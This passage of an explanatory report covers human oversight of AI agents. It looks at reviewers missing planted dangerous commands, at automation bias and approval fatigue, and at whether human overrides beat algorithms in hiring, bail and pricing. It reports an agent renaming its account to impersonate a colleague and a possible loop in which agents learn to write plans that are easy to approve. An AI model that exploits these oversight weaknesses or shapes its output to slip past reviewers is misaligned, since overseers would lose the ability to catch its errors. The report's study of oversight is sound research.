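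Restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has already done to the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An early check would have saved most of those turns, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Restoring the agent can also cause new harm, because an agent that has lost its record of a payment may pay again. In one benchmark they cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

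Some irreversible actions can wait, however. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked them together. If the shop held its emails for an hour and the developer checked at least once an hour, a periodic check could catch a bad email before it went out, but every good email would also go out an hour late.

### Models of whole workflows

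Several recent models extend these calculations from single actions and tasks to whole workflows. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, calculate what it costs to handle a case, such as a purchase order, that requires several decisions. In simplified notation, their equation is

cost per case = a·n + (h − a)·e + λ·w

Here n is the average number of decisions in a case, and e is the number that the agent passes to a person. A decision costs a if the agent makes it alone and h if a person is involved. The agent makes w errors per case in the decisions it keeps, and each error costs λ. Passing a decision to a person is worthwhile if the agent's chance of error times λ exceeds the extra cost, h − a. This is the single-action inequality for a reviewer who never misses an error or stops a sound action.

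Pal and Bhattacharya tested the idea with a simulated agent on real records of 251,734 purchase cases from a multinational company. The agent learned from the earlier 80% of cases which step most often came next. In the later cases, its choice counted as correct if it matched the recorded step. It passed a decision to a person if the situation was rare, if a lot of money was at stake, or if the next step had varied too much in the past. Loosening the rule about variation cut human decisions per case from 3.02 to 1.90, but the share of cases completed without an error fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. The stricter rule therefore required about 11 more human decisions for each additional error-free case. Pal and Bhattacharya give no figure for λ, so their results can't show whether those extra decisions were worthwhile.

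The low success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The agent tested could only copy the most common step, and the test counted any departure from the records as an error, even if it would have worked just as well. The test also favored the people, since it counted all their decisions as correct.

The records also show why people can be involved in most cases even when they review a modest share of actions. Under one strict setting, the agent could make 53.3% of decisions alone, but only 7.1% of cases ran from start to finish without a person. A looser setting raised these figures to 72.2% and 49.6%. Much of the increase came from a few situations that occur in most cases.

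In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) models how long a system can run before somebody has to step in. Quality drifts slowly downwards as conditions change, and the maximum autonomous time is the spare quality divided by the rate of drift. Azevedo's example is a partly reconstructed software workflow that can get at most 86% of its output right and needs to get 75% right. The workflow's complexity uses up 4.6 percentage points of that margin, which leaves 6.4 points of spare quality. If quality falls by 1.2 points per unit of time, the system can run for about 5.3 units. Halving the drift would double that time. The formula gives a deadline and ignores the cost of checking.

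Small errors in the inputs can change the answer a lot. If the workflow could get only 82% right, the buffer would shrink to 2.4 points and the time to two units. Azevedo tested the formula only in simulations built on the same assumptions, including a fixed catch rate and agents that don't adapt to being reviewed. Even in those simulations, the formula overestimated the times by about 20%.

The model also gives the smallest share of work that people must review to reach a quality target. An agent that gets 55% of its work right needs to gain 25 percentage points to reach 80%. A reviewer who catches 65% of errors can add at most 29 points by reviewing everything, so people would have to review at least 85% of the work. If the reviewer caught less than about 56% of errors, even reviewing everything wouldn't be enough.

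Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, also start from a target, which avoids having to put a price on errors. Their method, READY, looks for the least human review that makes an agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. The agent finishes a case and states how confident it is, and a person reviews the case if the confidence is below a threshold. If the agent keeps a share k of the cases and gets a share q of those right, and reviewers get a share r of the rest right, then

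reliability = k·q + (1 − k)·r

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, using half of the cases to set each system's threshold and the other half to test it. In one audit, the systems had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%.

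Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. The formula gives it an accuracy of about 84% on the cases it kept, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. An agent whose confidence reliably predicts its errors can save its overseers a lot of work, even if it is no more accurate overall.

Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%, although they were equally accurate on the first half of the cases and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. The exact gap deserves some caution, because an agent that uses only a few confidence levels leaves few thresholds to choose from. The nearest available threshold made Qwen far more reliable than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

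The study used real answers from the agents but no real human reviews. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, although these would tend to be the harder ones. They also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to meet the target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If real reviewers got only 80% right, three of the 15 systems that met the target, including GPT-5.4, would miss it.

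## Why reviewers catch less when they are asked more

The reviewer's catch rate is constant in both Young's formula and the single-action inequality. Experiments suggest that it falls as requests accumulate and that it can be low from the start.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to study how well people review an agent's commands. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behavior mattered. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

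The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers who had seen few requests approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would therefore solve only part of the problem.

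The testers blocked six commands that the automated reviewer allowed. The totals imply that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Adding the testers' review to the automated one would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the automated reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers and the automated reviewer seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands, the weakness of second checks that Wang and colleagues warned about.

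A tester has little reason to protect a made-up project, so developers may be more careful with their own code. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to see. A developer could catch dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did and still miss most of them.

The fall to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If the swap came after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point. The experiment also didn't report how often either reviewer wrongly overrode the agent, which matters because a reviewer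 that refused everything would have caught 100% of the planted commands.

Anthropic also looked at real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

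### Automation bias and complacency

Aviation researchers who studied similar failures in the 1990s distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when a developer misses a broken payment page that an agent's summary left out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Approving an agent's dangerous command is an error of this kind.

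*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice about six others. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

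Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On the other six events, students with the aid followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times (65%), although the gauges or map contradicted it. Almost a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Too much trust in the aid therefore doesn't explain these errors.

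Students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated their failure to catch the aid's errors as an alarming sign about modern cockpits. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and students without it to 83.7, because the aid helped with the 88 events it got right. People who rarely catch a machine's errors can still do better with it than alone, if it makes few errors.

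Complacency means checking a reliable machine too rarely. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment, and it affects experts as well as novices. A developer who starts an agent and then answers email is in a similar position.

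But reviewers can make commission errors even when they look at the gauge. They may read it and decide that the computer must be right, or look at it without taking in the number. More frequent requests might get an inattentive reviewer to look at the screen, but they won't help one who is already looking and defers to the computer.

### Declining vigilance and rare errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, cites vigilance studies as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

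Vigilance declines with time spent watching, while approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two effects, because testers who had answered more requests had probably also been working longer.

Rarity can lower the catch rate even for a reviewer who never tires. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each command looks and refuses those above some threshold. The scores of sound commands follow a bell curve, and the scores of dangerous commands follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Let p be the share of commands that are dangerous, and suppose that missing one is k times as bad as refusing a sound one. The threshold that does the least harm, measured in standard deviations above the average sound command, is

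1 + ½ · ln((1 − p) / (k·p))

This gives the following results:

| Share of commands that are dangerous | Badness of a miss (k) | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 75% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 31% | 0.6% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive and tries equally hard in every row. When dangerous commands are rare, a slightly suspicious one is almost certainly safe, so a sensible reviewer approves it.

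Extra requests can have this effect too. Suppose that 1% of the commands a reviewer sees are dangerous, and the agent then starts asking about ten times as many commands, with all the added ones harmless. The dangerous share falls to 0.1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 75% to 31%, even without fatigue. Real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, but someone who has approved 300 harmless commands in a row has learned roughly how rare dangerous ones are.

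### Confident reviewers who miss defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent, and planted a defect in four of the six. Two of these defects made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. The other two were silent, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Because the tasks were short and most contained a defect, neither long hours nor rare errors can explain the results.

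Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. One task asked the agent to add up a customer's charges, and the planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily expose this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

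| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

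In 29 of the 43 failures, the reviewer never tested anything specific to the task. Even so, a log of their work would record plenty of activity. Participants who fixed a defect didn't type faster or move the cursor more than those who missed it, but they spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

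Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). Practice may explain part of the improvement. Confidence was a poor guide both before and after they saw the results, so an overseer's confidence in an agent's work is weak evidence that the work is sound.

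A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to make reviewers relax, so they would be less careful most of the time with an agent that is usually right.

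The overall fix rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The study also didn't vary the number of requests, so it can't measure fatigue. It does show that alert people can miss most defects even when they have few tasks and errors are frequent.

### When more requests let more danger through

Extra requests make a system less safe only if they weaken the review of commands that the person would have seen anyway. The catch rate can fall without this happening, because a tired reviewer who catches 5% of the additional dangerous commands still stops more of them than one who never sees them.

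Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how this could happen. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability r, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and on a capacity C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

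Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and varied the guard's threshold. The safest setting never escalated everything:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all actions are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

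According to the formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has an average reliability of about 48% over all 125 actions. If the guard escalates only 80 of them (64%), the average rises to about 65%. The guard then lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer catches enough more of the others to produce the overall gain.

This works only if the guard can distinguish risky actions from routine ones. If it picked the 80 actions at random, and the dangerous ones were spread evenly, the reviewer would see 64% of the dangerous actions and catch 65% of those, so about 59% would get through. Escalating everything would let through about 52%. In this model, if the guard can't distinguish them, asking about more actions is safer even though the reviewer gets tired.

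Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. Assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect is especially generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on. But multiplying every value of r by the same fraction wouldn't change the safest share, because catches would shrink in proportion at every setting. The safest share depends on how steeply reliability falls. The testers' rate dropped to about 30% of its early level and Turan's reviewer drops to 20%, so the assumed decline is not wildly different from the one relevant measurement.

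The 64% is not a sensible target for real agents because Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. In ordinary work, nearly all actions are sound, so a good guard should probably escalate far fewer. The count of dangerous actions is also open to dispute because it rests on Turan's own labels. A language model that labelled the same actions in three different roles called 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as a "cautious" one.

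### The price of vigilance

Reviewers may also check less carefully because careful checking is no longer worth the effort. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon made this argument in 2025 about employees who review an AI system's work.

Suppose a company can't see how carefully an employee reads, so it pays a bonus R for each action that turns out right. Reading properly takes £1 worth of effort and catches every error. If the agent errs with probability p, approving without reading earns the bonus with probability 1 − p, and reading earns it for certain. Reading is therefore worth p·R to the employee, who will do it only if

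p·R ≥ £1

If one action in ten is wrong, a bonus of £10 is enough. At one in a hundred it has to be £100, and at one in a thousand, £1,000. Almost all actions are right, so the company pays this bonus almost every time. With an agent that is wrong once in a thousand actions, it spends about £1,000 per action to get £1 worth of attention.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct result, and the employee is indifferent to risk, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated bonuses can't stop the growth, but their proven minimum cost rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors become ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, that logarithm grows by only half. A more complicated scheme might therefore be much cheaper,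 although the proof doesn't show that one exists.

Fines would also be cheaper than bonuses. A £1,000 fine for each missed error would motivate reviewers as much as the £1,000 bonus, and the company would rarely have to collect it. However, pay cannot be negative in the model, and few employees would sign such a contract.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the company plants a known error in 5% of the actions and pays employees £20 for each one they catch, reading is worth an average of £1 per action to them, however good the agent is. The payments cost the company about £1 per action. This works only if employees can't tell planted errors from ordinary work.

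An article in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, says a company might also rationally delay adopting better AI, run it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look.

The argument applies less directly to developers who oversee their own agents, since they suffer from missed errors themselves and need no bonus. But the single-action inequality implies that even they have less reason to read as the agent improves. The incentive problem is worst where the reviewer doesn't bear the loss, as when a clerk approves an agent's payments from someone else's account.

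### Losing the picture and the skill

An overseer who hasn't been following the work also lacks the knowledge needed to judge it. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, meaning a current understanding of what a system is doing and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have that time, and neither does a developer who returns from lunch to a request to approve the forty-first command in a chain they haven't followed.

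Skill fades more slowly than awareness, over months or years. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She adds that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this background. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training.

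*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns this into a formula. Let h be the share of cases that a person works through without relying on the machine, π the machine's failure rate, φ the skill gained from each failure, and γ the speed at which unused skill fades. The model assumes that people learn only from failures. Skill then holds steady when the gain, φ·π·h, equals the loss, γ·(1 − h), which gives a minimum share of

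h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

If γ is a tenth of φ and the machine fails in 10% of cases, the person must work through half of all cases to keep their skill. If the machine fails in 1% of cases, the share rises to 91%. For radiologists, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine in ten, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the machine.

These high figures depend on the assumption that checking correct work teaches nothing. If checking a correct result teaches a tenth as much as finding a failure, the shares in the illustration fall to 34% and 48%. The paper's point that more reliable machines require more practice still holds, but the amount required is much smaller.

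Some evidence suggests that such skills matter for overseeing agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A developer who uses agents every day and lets their programming lapse could therefore become a worse reviewer. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 said a leading concern was the related problem of losing their own understanding of the code. The survey didn't measure whether they had lost any, though, and researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months or years to find out how fast the skill declines.

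### Remedies and how well they work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these effects in one claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgment and expertise that good supervision needs, and that current products make this worse. The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports a decline within a session, but most of the evidence for a lasting decline comes from other uses of automation and from people's own reports.

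Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they haven't shown that it has happened. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. A tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent and confident, and if developers count those approvals as successes, training favors agents whose plans are easy to approve. Those agents then get even less scrutiny.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

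- **Friction** makes the overseer think before approving, for example by writing down their own decision before they see the agent's.
- **Decision design** saves attention for choices that need it. The agent might finish a whole unit of work and present it for a single review.
- **Monitoring of the overseer** looks for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It can also include planted errors, which the authors call canaries.
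- **Training** includes regular practice at doing the work without AI.
- **Scheduling** covers enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts.
- **Role design** gives oversight to people who have the expertise, and who don't gain from approving.

Only some of these have direct evidence, and it is mixed. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error, so adding a second reviewer may not fix the problem.

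Making people accountable isn't a simple remedy either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and told some of them they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Better displays can speed up a review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people had a detailed list of the agent's steps, but 16 of 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result. One participant trusted a log entry listing three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a display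 that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, people found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to count as a meaningful gain. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher than before. A modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected in a study of 12 people, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

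Planted errors have a better theoretical basis. They reward careful reading, measure the catch rate directly, and make errors less rare. In the threshold model, increasing the share of dangerous commands from 1% to 5% raises the catch rate from 75% to 93%, but it also raises the wrong-override rate from 9% to 30%, because the reviewer becomes suspicious of everything. Similarly, Bainbridge objected to artificial computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers immediately when they have met a planted error might limit the damage to trust, though they would still wrongly refuse sound actions more often. Mitchell and colleagues add that any monitoring of overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

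They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The finding, from only 36 people, that experienced users of agents were no better at catching silent defects gives this argument some support.

Breaks and rotation make sense given the old finding that vigilance lasts about half an hour, but a rested overseer still faces just as many routine requests. Removing those requests from review addresses both fatigue and the rarity of dangerous requests. Researchers have begun to test ways of doing this, including in a 113-person comparison of permission designs. The benefit depends on which requests are removed. If they are chosen no better than at random, Turan's model implies that more dangerous requests will get through than if the tired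 reviewer had seen everything.

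## Whether human overrides improve on the agent's choice

To correct an agent's mistake, an overseer has to notice it and choose something better. Some overrides replace a sound choice with a worse one. Whether overrides help on balance is hard to determine, because an override usually removes the evidence needed to judge it. If a developer stops an agent from changing a shipping rule, for example, nobody learns what the change would have done.

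### The missing outcome

The value of an override is the result of the person's choice minus the result the agent's choice would have had, and only the first can be observed. Comparing overridden cases with those people left alone can be misleading, because people tend to step in when a job is going badly. An overseer could rescue half of all failing jobs and still have a lower success rate than the agent has on the easy jobs that nobody touched.

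Testing the person and the agent separately doesn't show whether overrides help, because that also depends on how well the person chooses which decisions to override. Suppose an agent gets 95% of 1,000 decisions right, and its overseer, working alone, would get 85% right. The overseer overrides 40 decisions. If the agent was right in 20 of those and the overseer is right in 28, the overrides add eight correct decisions, even though the overseer is less accurate overall. If the overseer had picked the 40 at random, the agent would have been right in about 38 and the overseer in about 34, a loss of about four correct decisions.

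### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms had introduced an online questionnaire that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked. The study counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant while another with a better rating went unhired. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after testing began. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

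The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, which mattered because the firms spent weeks training new workers and half of them left within about 99 days. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who overruled it more should have ended up with better workers. For the firms that also recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

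The firms' records show hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants turned the job down. The researchers adjusted for the location, the local labor market and the mix of applicants. Managers also hired some passed-over applicants in a later month, which let the researchers compare how long they and the people chosen ahead of them stayed in the job. Greens who had to wait stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, which could be chance. The gap was clearer when a manager had chosen a red applicant first. Yellows who had waited stayed about 12% longer than that applicant, and greens about 14% longer.

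Managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but these results don't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who overruled the test three times a year, each time for good reason, would be in the group that did well.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges decide which defendants go free before trial. By law they should release most people while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. A risk score, which is a simple tally of points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, recommends release or detention. The version in the study came into use in 2016. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode 18% of the recommendations, rejecting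 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A released defendant may commit a new offense, which reveals the judge's mistake, but nobody can tell what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Lenient judges will also see more misconduct simply because they release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

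To estimate how that rule would have performed, they needed the misconduct rate among all low-scoring defendants, including those in jail. They could estimate this rate because the court's rota assigns judges to cases more or less by chance, so every judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose that judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and that judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group.

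Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants with similar scores, and had similar years of experience. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while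 on release.

Letting only the best judges override would require identifying them, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to do that reliably, even with an average of 600 cases each. A company with a few dozen overrides per reviewer would find it even harder to identify its best reviewers.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve the overrides. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing reelection accepted many more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

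### Blocking overrides at random

The cleanest way to learn what would have happened without an override is to let people make their overrides and then secretly cancel some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which the online fashion retailer Zalando did this with its category managers' price changes. An algorithm sets each product's discount separately for each country. The managers, who know the fashion trade well, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one, but their price applies in every country.

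The first experiment ran for 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. For safety, it included only the half of overrides that looked worst beforehand, judged by comparing the predicted profit margins at the human's price and the algorithm's price. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because the overrides had left little profit to start with.

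The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking every override cut revenue by 38% and had no statistically significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the half of overrides that looked better in advance reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that increase could be due to chance.

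So at Zalando a simple prediction could separate good overrides from bad ones before anyone acted on them, which the bail study couldn't do for individual judges. But the experiments lasted only two weeks, and a deep discount may be meant to clear stock before the season ends. An override that lost money during the experiment might have saved money later.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found a similar split at a retailer of replacement car parts. When merchants overrode a data-driven tool for managing stock, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. Growing products have short sales histories, so the tool had less data to learn from. *Automation, Decision Making and Business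 to Business Pricing* also finds that a pricing model usually sets better prices than the salespeople it imitates, but that human judgment is best for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

Human overrides seem to help most where the machine has little data or the person knows something it doesn't. It is unclear how far this applies to current AI agents. The hiring test, the risk score and the stock tool were narrow programs from the 2010s that worked from a fixed set of inputs. When an agent can read the whole code base and the developer's old emails, its overseer knows fewer things that the agent doesn't. But such an agent can go wrong in many more ways than a program that only picks a discount.

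### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better at creating content. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone.

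The benchmark is demanding because a combination of person and machine can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. Many of the experiments tested people who received advice, not overseers who step in only occasionally.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all the systems predate today's agents. Since then, AI has overtaken people at many more tasks. If combining people with AI still helps mainly on tasks that people do better, it should now help on fewer tasks. But the pooled result doesn't measure the effect of a person overriding one step in two hundred.

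### Eight people correcting a robot

In a simulation, researchers can score the choice that the person rejected. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q-OIL*, which mainly presents a method for training robots from human corrections. Eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object. They could take over at any time with a handheld controller. The researchers had separately trained a reference model for each task, which estimated how many steps remained to the goal after any action, whether the robot's or the person's.

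The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The figure would be about 50% if the two were equally good, so the corrections helped, but only barely at the low end. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took control.

People intervened when the robot's progress had stalled for a while. The quality of its current action was about the same when they intervened as when they didn't. Waiting for a stall is reasonable for someone who can't judge each small movement, but people who do so often correct the robot after it has already made the mistake. A developer who interrupts a coding agent after ten minutes without progress may be reacting in the same way.

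Taking over partway also seems to be harder than doing the whole job. By the reference model's estimate, people's actions during interventions led to routes 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for people demonstrating the task. Demonstrators don't have to move the arm out of an awkward position they didn't put it in.

The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues had only eight participants, and its reference model was a trained program that may have undervalued unfamiliar but workable routes. The robot was also still learning. A better robot would make fewer bad moves, so the same people would probably improve on its choices less often.

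The method could also work for software agents. When a person overrides the agent, a developer could copy the test environment, let the agent carry out its original plan in the copy, and compare the result with that of the override. This would take little effort for code, but it wouldn't work for an email to a real customer.

### When an uncertain agent gains from a veto

The evidence so far concerns how good overrides are. A separate line of theory starts from the agent's side and works out when it should let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game with one action and one decision. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the overseer, but it isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

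- It can act at once, which gives the overseer a value U that the agent can only estimate.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
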